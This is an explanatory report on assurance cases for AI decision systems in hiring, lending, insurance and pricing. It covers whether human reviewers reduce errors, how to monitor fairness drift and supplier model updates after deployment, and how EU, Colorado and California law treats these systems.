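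Other places have moved from disclosure to bans. By mid-November 2026, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle had banned some forms of surveillance pricing, according to Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*. New Jersey's ban applies to groceries and covers personal data from websites and from cameras and sensors in shops (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, which let shops change prices quickly (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026).

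New York's city council approved a broader ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5 and sent it to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who welcomed it. The ban would allow fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempt genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students. The state legislature passed its own ban in June, but Smalley reported in mid-November that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it.

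The city's bill restricts pricing based on personal data but lets businesses respond to local supply and demand, so the reason for a price matters legally. Consumer Reports warns that location data can blur the difference. People in a neighbourhood with few shops and poor transport may keep ordering deliveries at a high fee because they have no alternative, and a company could describe that as local demand. The invented grocer could test whether a shortage of vans explains its higher fees by comparing neighbourhoods where delivery costs are similar and its vans are equally busy. If customers in the neighbourhoods with no other grocer still pay more, the shortage isn't the reason.

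## Does a human reviewer make the decision safe?

Companies often answer criticism of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. State Farm said so about its claims tools, and UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide. In an assurance case, a company would argue that the software makes mistakes but the remaining risk is acceptable because staff check its output before anyone acts on it.

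The argument depends on four smaller claims. The reviewer must see the case, such as the CV or the claim file, and not just a score. She must have enough time and information to judge it, and be free to disagree without getting into trouble. She must also disagree more often when the software is wrong than when it is right. This last claim is the hardest to support and matters most, because a reviewer who disagrees at random usually adds mistakes.

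### When review adds mistakes

Suppose software gets a share *e* of decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturn a share *w* of the right ones. If there are only two possible outcomes, such as approval and refusal, then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 loan applications wrong. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of those errors, 70 remain. If they also overturn 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, they add 45 new errors. The review has then raised the error rate from 10 to 11.5 per cent, although the lender could truthfully point to 30 customers whose cases its staff corrected.

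Review lowers the error rate *e* only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn and *w* is the share of right decisions they overturn. At an error rate of 10 per cent, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The more accurate the software, the higher this ratio must be. If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time and reviewers overturn 5 per cent of right decisions, the error rate rises to 4.9 per cent even if they catch every mistake.

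The same reviewers could reduce errors if the lender sent them only borderline applications. If the software gets 30 per cent of those wrong, review with the original catch rate cuts the figure to 24.5 per cent. The formula also counts every error equally, which may not suit a lender that reviews only refusals. Its staff then give a loan to a creditworthy person each time they catch a mistake, and to someone who will probably default each time they add one. A lender might accept more errors in total in order to lend to more creditworthy people, but it should say so in its case.

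### Experiments on reviewers

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased hiring recommendations. In the University of Washington study, 528 people recruited online completed 1,526 usable trials covering 16 occupations. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

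For well-paid jobs, participants without recommendations favoured the white candidates 49 per cent of the time. That rose to 90 per cent when the software recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the software had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on tests of three real language models, it favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the software recommended only non-white candidates.

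These results come from the trials in which participants were more attentive. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the software never recommended.

Following the software did not lead participants to choose worse candidates, because the four main candidates were equally good. Each participant also saw only two biased shortlists, too few to reveal a pattern. A recruiter looking at a single shortlist is in much the same position, so the experiment is good evidence that reviewers can miss a bias that shows up only across many cases. It is weaker evidence about whether they would choose a clearly better candidate whom the software had ranked last.

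*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with professionals for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more. The researchers randomly gave 460 of the staff no software, 474 a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

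Staff were equally likely to follow either model, even though the researchers had warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Staff favoured women when they had no software, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The staff didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, so by overruling it they lost much of its accuracy without removing its bias. That accuracy may be overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test set. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the staff, participants put their company's interests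 ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

People followed the software closely in the American experiment and loosely in the European one, but the software's bias affected their decisions in both. An employer therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the software. They may rarely overrule it because it is usually right, or often overrule it because of their own prejudices.

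### Where review might help

There is less evidence that review works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But in the researchers' own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. When they gave participants a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task, choices that went against stereotypes seemed to increase by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

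A reviewer probably helps most when she can get information the software lacks. A claims handler who phones a claimant and learns that the missing receipt burned in a kitchen fire has a reason to disagree with a fraud score. A handler who sees only the score and a summary of the file has little basis for disagreeing. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The calculation gives some support for sending such cases to people, since software is likely to be wrong more often there. But reviewers may also find these cases hard, and the gain disappears if they overturn more of the software's correct decisions.

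People may also want a human decision for reasons that have little to do with error rates. A refused applicant may want someone to listen to her and to hold responsible. A case can include these benefits, but they aren't evidence that review reduces mistakes.

The invented warehouse employer could test that claim. It would take 200 old applications on which an independent panel agreed and change the software's score on 40 of them to a wrong one. It would then mix all 200 into recruiters' ordinary work, with no real applicant's job at stake. Suppose recruiters correct 24 of the 40 wrong scores and overrule 8 of the 160 right ones. Then *c* is 60 per cent and *w* is 5 per cent, and review would cut an error rate of 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent. But with only 40 wrong scores in the test, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 75 per cent, and at 45 per cent review would not change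 the error rate. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the employer should model them on errors it has already found.

### California's test of human involvement

California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply only when a business makes a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, considers it along with any other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, if any of these conditions is missing, the decision counts under the rules as one made without human involvement.

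A company that passes the test avoids the duties, so it has an incentive to describe its reviewers generously. The California Privacy Protection Agency told commenters on the rules that the criteria needed no further clarification. The criteria include no minimum time per case and no required rate of catching errors, so a recruiter who read every file carefully but missed every mistake could meet them.

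Time may be the practical obstacle. The law firm Littler warns that the required human involvement may not be practical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Reviewing the warehouse employer's 3,000 CVs at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one recruiter's time. A company filling 200 posts can spare that time, but it may have bought the software to avoid this work.

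### Colorado's meaningful human review

In Colorado, human review matters at two points. The first is before the decision, when it can affect whether the software had enough influence for the law to apply. The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that under these rules, the state presumes a score or ranking mattered if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree.

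Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to an October draft that applied the presumption when the output matched the outcome. He argued that it would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently, and so would penalise accurate software. The objection has some merit, because agreement alone doesn't show that the software influenced anyone. But a reviewer's assurance that she would have decided the same way isn't much better evidence. The employer could have recruiters record a verdict on a random share of CVs before they see the score. If they rarely change those verdicts after seeing it, the employer has evidence of independent judgement on those CVs.

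The second point comes after an adverse decision, when the person can ask for the "meaningful human review" described earlier for insurance. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how detailed such a duty could be, though the department later revised it. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and automated decision software could not assist her. The company would have to answer within 45 days and keep a record of her training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her and her written reasons.

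Two details in the draft would have weakened the evidence. First, it treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, which would count the 45 correct decisions overturned in the loan example as successes. Second, in an example where a shop refuses a customer a credit card, the reviewer checks only that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, so the review would catch a malfunction but not a badly chosen limit.

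The requirements in Colorado's statute overlap with California's, and similar evidence could support both.

| | California | Colorado | Evidence a company could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Is trained, and can learn the output's purpose, limits and main factors | Reviewers explain the output correctly on sample files |
| Information | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Logs of documents opened and time spent, including on busy days |
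| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override it | Overrides that managers let stand, and no penalties for making them |
| Independence | No separate condition | Does not default to the output | Verdicts recorded before seeing the score, and tests with planted errors |

Logs can more easily show that a reviewer didn't consider a case than that they did. Review times as short as those alleged in the PxDx lawsuit would rule out real consideration, but a file being open for ten minutes doesn't show that anyone thought about it.

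### Before the decision or after it

Human review before a decision can cover everyone, including people who would never complain, and can stop a mistake before it does harm. But the reviewer often sees the AI's score and hears nothing from the applicant. An appeal can bring in new facts and a new reviewer, but only for people who ask for one. California generally requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it, with some exceptions for hiring. That person must also know how to interpret the system's output, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

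Appeals are less likely to add mistakes, but they may correct very few. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Ten of those 100 people appeal and 8 win, while 18 of the other 900 appeal and 2 win. The appeals correct 8 wrong refusals but overturn 2 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 100 to 94. In hiring, even a successful appeal may come too late. The August draft would have suspended an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but an employer can hardly hold a post open for 45 days in case one of 2,400 rejected applicants wins an appeal.

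The people least likely to appeal are probably those who don't know that software was involved, can't tell what it got wrong, or are too ill or busy. A graduate student's comment on the Colorado rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), argues that people can't object to a decision until they can identify its grounds. The Colorado General Assembly requires notices to be reasonably accessible to disabled people and to those with limited English, who might otherwise never learn that they can ask for a review.

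A lender can find out whom its appeals process misses by comparing the people who appeal with a random sample of the people it wrongly refused. If agency workers account for 30 per cent of the wrongful refusals but only 5 per cent of the appeals, the lender should review their refusals without waiting for them to appeal.

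## What keeps the case true after deployment?

The warehouse employer's evidence comes from testing one version of its software on one year's applicants. If the applicants or the software change, that evidence may no longer support the top claim, even though every figure in the case was correct. Drift means a change in the people assessed, the data or the model.

### Four ways a case goes stale

In each of these invented examples, the case was sound when its owner wrote it.

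A change in who applies can make the case false even if the software stays the same. For example, a lender might wrongly refuse 30 per cent of creditworthy agency workers and 8 per cent of other creditworthy applicants. If agency workers make up 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants, the overall rate of wrongful refusals is about 9 per cent. If the lender then advertises in an app for temporary workers and the agency workers' share rises to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 12 per cent. A case that claimed the rate would stay within 10 per cent would then be false.

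People may also adapt to the system. Warehouse applicants might learn that the software favours CVs that repeat the wording of the job advert, and ask a chatbot to rewrite theirs. The score would then partly measure who had tailored their CV, and would predict performance less well than it did in the employer's trial.

A system's own decisions can shape the data its owner later uses to retrain it. Suppose two districts of equal size each produce 100 fraudulent insurance claims a year, and the software sends investigators to 60 per cent of claims in one district and 20 per cent in the other. If it picks claims no better than chance within each district, the investigators find about 60 frauds in the first and 20 in the second. A new model trained on those records would treat people in the first district as three times as likely to commit fraud, and would send even more investigators there.

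Finally, the supplier may update the model. A new version might lower applicants' scores for career breaks that the old one ignored, and the employer might not know that anything had changed.

### Tying claims to live measurements

A dynamic assurance case links its claims to measurements that continue while the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires "safety performance indicators", each of which is tied to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim has failed, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

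Indicators can also cover assumptions, according to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). For example, the bank that assumed next year's payslips would look like this year's could count the payslips that arrive in an unfamiliar format. Software such as the evidence-collection tool from Sabuncuoglu and colleagues can keep the figures current.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators give earlier warning. UL 4600 requires more than lagging indicators, and the COMPAS data illustrate why. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed those data in date order to simulate live monitoring. A high-risk rating could be confirmed as wrong only after the defendant had gone two years without reoffending. Once those outcomes started to arrive, the monitoring detected the racial gap in false positive rates in less than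 a month.

A lender can face a similar wait to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never finds out for the people it refuses. But it knows every day how many agency workers apply and how many it refuses. A jump in either figure is a reason to check those decisions, though it doesn't prove that the refusals are wrong.

### One claim and its alarm

The warehouse employer could claim in its case that "of the applicants we don't interview, no more than 10 per cent would have got an interview from a recruiter who couldn't see their rank." About 200 applicants a month aren't interviewed. To produce the indicator, recruiters read 20 of those CVs at random and count the applicants they would have interviewed. If the true rate were 10 per cent, they would find two in an average month. If that rate doubled, 20 more capable applicants would miss an interview every month.

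The employer then has to choose the limit. The table compares four alarm rules for true rates of 10 and 20 per cent.

| Alarm sounds when | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra capable applicants missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters find 4 or more in a month | 8 months | 1.7 months | 34 |
| They find 5 or more | 23 months | 2.7 months | 54 |
| They find 6 or more | 89 months | 5.1 months | 102 |
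| A running total reaches 4 | 125 months | 4.2 months | 85 |

Each month, the employer adds that month's count to the running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM, then subtracts three and resets the total to zero if it is negative. This rule does better than the six-in-a-month rule on both measures because several slightly bad months in a row can trigger it.

Applicants lose interviews when an alarm comes late, but the employer has to do the extra checking after a false one. The employer therefore has a reason to set the limit too high, and should justify its choice in the case. A limit of five a month seems reasonable here, since one false alarm every two years is a small burden. Reading 40 CVs a month, with the alarm set at eight, would cut the delay from 2.7 months to 1.8 without making false alarms more frequent. At five minutes per CV, the extra reading would take 100 minutes a month.

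The employer should also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, recruiters might read another 100 low-ranked CVs within a week. If they would have interviewed about 10 of those applicants, the employer records a false alarm. If the number is nearer 20, recruiters stop using the ranking, reconsider recent applicants it ranked low, and look for the cause. The employer then repairs the software or narrows the claim.

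An alarm needs testing too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a running-total alarm on 21 combinations of model and data set, after adjusting the models to reduce gaps between groups. Nine set off the alarm almost at once, because the adjustment had never brought the gap below the limit of 0.1. Five set it off during a simulated change, and seven never did, including the models for Lending Club loans. In one of those seven, a model for student data, the gap peaked at about 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough to set off the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each simulated change, so the results show how the alarm behaves but give little evidence of how quickly real lending models go wrong.

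*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a similar alarm on synthetic patient records. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated patient group than on the disease the model predicted. A limit tuned on one group didn't suit another, so an employer with several depots should check its limit at each one.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many deployers build on a general-purpose model that another company runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about changes to their models. Seven publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one that produced those results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months across ten documented releases.

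Five of the nine document a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. This helps, but the supplier may still change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model, and it eventually retires old versions. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and standard access, so a large customer with a private contract may know more.

Measurements can also reveal changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each gave for the next piece of text. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests a change in the model or its hardware. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23 per cent of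 the services they could reach on one large gateway return these probabilities, and a shift doesn't show whether any applicant would get a different decision.

To find that out, a deployer can rerun old cases. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

*D* = number of cases with a different outcome / number of cases tested

The employer should also check who gained and who lost. In an invented test with 500 men and 500 women, the old version selects 100 of each. The new version drops 40 of these and selects 40 others, so *D* is 8 per cent and the total is still 200. If it drops 30 women and 10 men, and adds 10 women and 30 men, it selects 80 women and 120 men, and the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.67.

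*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes making such tests a condition of adopting an update. The deployer writes down how the model must behave, groups its tests by type of risk, and holds back the update if any group fails to meet its threshold. A small trial with 25 programming prompts revealed problems with structured output that an overall score could have hidden. One model also wrote code that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti et al. suspect an unannounced change to the model, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a deployer should run each test several times before blaming the supplier.

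### What a change of model does to decisions

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues suggests how much changing models can affect bias. An employer that moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from favouring white names to favouring Black names, by 0.61 percentage points, and a later move to GPT-5.4-mini would have left no clear gap. A bias test of GPT-3.5 would therefore have given the wrong direction for GPT-4o-mini's bias. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 model versions and found that they got better at matching people to jobs, but bias related to education remained a problem.

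Differences can be much larger in credit. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four small language models matched pairs of mortgage applications, one from a mostly white neighbourhood and one from a minority neighbourhood. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 per cent of the matched applications from mostly white ones. Mistral-7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate. A lender that replaced Mistral with Llama could therefore introduce a gap of about 20 percentage points without changing its lending policy.

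These studies compare different models on test cases. Nobody appears to have published measurements of a live hiring, credit or insurance system before and after an update, although the companies that run these systems could produce such measurements from their own records.

### Dividing the evidence between developer and deployer

Neither side can keep the case current alone. The contract terms in this table are suggestions.

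| Question | Who can answer it | Useful contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced this score? | Developer | A fixed version for an agreed period, recorded beside every score |
| What does an update change? | Developer | 60 days' notice, covering filters and instructions as well as the model |
| Does it change decisions about our applicants? | Deployer | Access to both versions during the notice period, and permission to test them |
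| Who applied, and what happened to them? | Deployer | A duty to report patterns of error to the developer |

Getting permission to test can be an obstacle. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses so broadly that they discourage benchmarking.

A small employer can't negotiate with OpenAI for notice of model updates, but the vendor that sells it screening software might be able to. If neither can get notice, the employer should list "the model has not changed" as an assumption in the case and test it every week by rerunning a fixed set of CVs. *Mobley v. Workday* may clarify when a vendor is liable for discrimination, but employers would still need a way to find out when an update has changed their shortlists.

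### When to reopen the case

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for companies that run large models. A substantial change in what the model can do would require a full re-evaluation, a measured shift in its behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require disclosure. A deployer needs a stricter rule for components, since one new sentence in the instructions could alter every applicant's score. The warehouse employer could reopen its case

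- before it adopts a new model, instruction or cutoff
- when an alarm proves genuine
- before it uses the software for another job or depot
- after a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The owner needn't rebuild the safety case after every update. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The owner shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that the live indicators are within their limits. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of wrongful refusals by one percentage point, five updates could take it from 10 to 15 per cent and pass every comparison. The owner should therefore also keep a fixed limit. Finding "no statistically significant" decline means little if the test was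 too small to detect one.

### Complaints, overturned decisions and silence

Complaints, overturned decisions and incident reports are possible defeaters, and their weight depends on the claim. One wrongful refusal is compatible with a lender's claim that it refuses no more than 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants, but one confirmed use of race refutes a claim that it never uses race. For each overturned decision, staff should record whether the software was wrong, the data were wrong or the applicant supplied new facts. A decision that was reasonable on the original facts doesn't count against the software's accuracy, but many such cases suggest that the application form contains the wrong questions.

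Organisations often deal with complaints one at a time and miss patterns across them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the financial companies they are about, which must reply. This process focuses on individual problems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a municipal system in which complaints went to the caseworker responsible and nobody tracked error rates, so the developers might never have learned of a repeated mistake.

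Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to combine complaints. As each one arrives, their test checks whether any group makes up a suspiciously large share of the total. The reasoning rests on this relationship:

share of complaints / share of population = relative rate of harm × relative readiness to complain

Both quantities on the right compare the group with the average, and readiness means complaints per case of harm. Suppose renters make up 10 per cent of an insurer's claimants and 17.5 per cent of its complaints, a ratio of 1.75. If their readiness to complain is at most 25 per cent above average, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average claimant. Versions of the test, run on real reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports.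 The test also found known disparities in mortgage data, but Dai and colleagues had to assume which borrowers would complain.

The same relationship explains why a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working well. If renters are harmed twice as often as average but are half as likely to complain when harmed, the ratio is 1 and the complaints don't reveal the problem. A lender that checks 300 random refusals and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its refusals are wrong, but it learns almost nothing if 300 refused applicants don't complain.

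The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that the case still holds, because a claim can fail without any indicator crossing its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting serious harms that no indicator predicted. The warehouse employer could also run old records containing a known fault through its monitor to check that it raises an alert.

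## Does any law require an assurance case?

The warehouse employer's case would take months of testing and then years of monitoring, and few employers are likely to do this unless the law requires it. Britain requires safety cases from nuclear operators, but no law in the European Union, the United States or Britain appears to require one from an employer, insurer, lender or shop that uses AI to make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires much of the evidence that a case would use. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required some of that evidence, then replaced it in 2026 with a law that requires much less.

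### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those whose uses are listed in Annex III. Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What an assurance case would add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find foreseeable risks and reduce them until it judges the rest acceptable | Reasons why the people affected should accept that judgement |
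| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check for bias | Reasons to think that the data resemble a particular employer's applicants |
| Documentation | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | An explanation of why each test is enough |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Evidence that reviewers catch its mistakes |
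| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | A limit on wrongful rejections, with a defence of that limit |
| Conformity assessment | Check before launch that the system meets the requirements | A search for defeaters by someone independent |

The documentation duty comes closest to requiring an assurance case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the documents to "demonstrate" compliance in a form that authorities can assess. A developer could do this with an assurance case whose top claim is that the system complies. But it could also file test results and a description of its procedures without explaining why they are enough to show compliance.

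The amendment makes some evidence easier to get. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. Deployers may now do so too, if no other data would work and they delete the data afterwards. But they don't have to run these tests, and they can't share the data, which may stop an outside auditor from repeating the tests. The Act also requires a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to agree in writing with the supplier on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

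### Which of the four uses count as high-risk

Annex III covers two of the four uses well and the other two hardly at all.

| Use | High-risk? | Outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Yes | Scheduling interviews, or confirming a professional licence |
| Handling insurance claims | No, for private insurers | Health, home and motor claims |
| Assessing credit | Yes | Fraud detection, and some non-essential loans |
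| Setting prices | Only life and health insurance premiums | Car and home premiums, retail prices, and interest rates set by separate software |

Most of these details come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The guidelines aren't legally binding, but ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* calls them the main interpretation available. Insurers are watching them closely. Writing for Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, Hadjistyllis (2026) says the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act's rules.

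The high-risk category includes hiring software that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the category. A European version of the warehouse employer's software would therefore count as high-risk even if recruiters read every CV, whereas in California that review could exempt it.

The credit category includes scores that an agency produces for other companies. It excludes loans that the European Commission considers non-essential, such as those for travel, but the developer must show that its system is meant only for such loans. The exception for fraud detection is more troubling because it applies when finding fraud is the system's main purpose, even if a lender later uses the output to assess creditworthiness. If such a system wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged,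 the applicant could be refused a loan, and none of the duties in the first table would apply to the system.

The law's distinctions between uses of insurance software are hard to justify by the harm involved. Software that sets a health insurance premium is high-risk, but software that decides whether to pay a health claim is not, although the Commission accepts that the result may affect how people benefit from their insurance. A tool like nH Predict would probably not be high-risk if a private European insurer used it to decide when to stop paying for a patient's care, whereas AI that a public authority used to withdraw someone's health benefits would be.

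Annex III has no entry for retail prices. A separate EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose when they have personalised a price by automated means, but it doesn't require them to show that the price is fair.

### Developers check their own work

The European Commission's *Article 43* states that developers follow a procedure of "internal control" for everything in Annex III except biometric systems, such as face recognition. Annex III covers hiring, credit, and life and health insurance. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer checks its own quality management, then examines its own technical documents to see whether the system meets the requirements. A national authority can examine the documents later, but no outsider has to look for faults before the system goes on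 sale.

Technical standards could make these checks stricter. The law presumes that a developer who follows an official EU standard meets the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026, only one standard was out. It deals with quality management, so it can help a company organise its testing but is unlikely to specify how many capable applicants the company's software may miss.

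The missing standards are one reason the Act's high-risk duties for Annex III were delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment that delayed them also cites the slow appointment of national authorities.

A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council apply this exemption to a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of its CV software in November 2027 could sell the same design to new employers for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors of other systems have a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor.

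Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Lenders and life and health insurers must do this, but most private employers don't have to. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the authority but, as with other impact assessments, won't have to argue that their safeguards are enough.

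### Colorado changes course

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. Deployers generally needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment covering the system's purpose, known discrimination risks, performance and monitoring plan. The act didn't mention assurance cases. But a company accused of carelessness would have had to explain why its precautions were reasonable, and an assurance case would have been a good way to do that.

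Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, objecting that it regulated results regardless of intent. President Trump went further in a December 2025 executive order, suggesting that the act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. This worry has some basis, because equalising error rates can make a lender's predictions less accurate. But the act required reasonable care and did not require equal outcomes.

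Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and notify them of important updates. Deployers must tell people that they use the system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the part it played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision. The bill does not require anyone to assess the system's effects or test it for bias.

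Supporters of the change can argue that these rights help a refused applicant more directly than an impact assessment she never sees. They can also point out that companies still have a legal reason to test, because Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to AI decisions and following the new act is no defence. Courts will divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

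Critics have the better argument about evidence. A woman whom the software ranks too low can ask for a review, but she can't tell from her own case whether it ranks women too low in general. She can correct the dates of her last job but not her score, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded predictions and scores from the right to correction. A developer has to disclose only "known" limitations and risks, so one that tests less may have less to disclose.

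Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. His rules are in place, but he cannot bring an enforcement case until the duties apply in January. His first report on enforcement is due in January 2028.

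### California and the federal government

California's privacy regulations require a business covered by the state's privacy act to carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. For systems already in use, the deadline is the end of 2027. The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy, which can include discrimination, against the benefits. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use if the risks outweigh the benefits, so the assessment contains the beginnings of an argument. But the business weighs these itself and sends the state privacy agency only a summary unless the agency asks for more. Enough human involvement can also remove this duty, although a business that handles sensitive data may still have to do the assessment. The list of significant decisions excludes insurance and ordinary retail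 prices.

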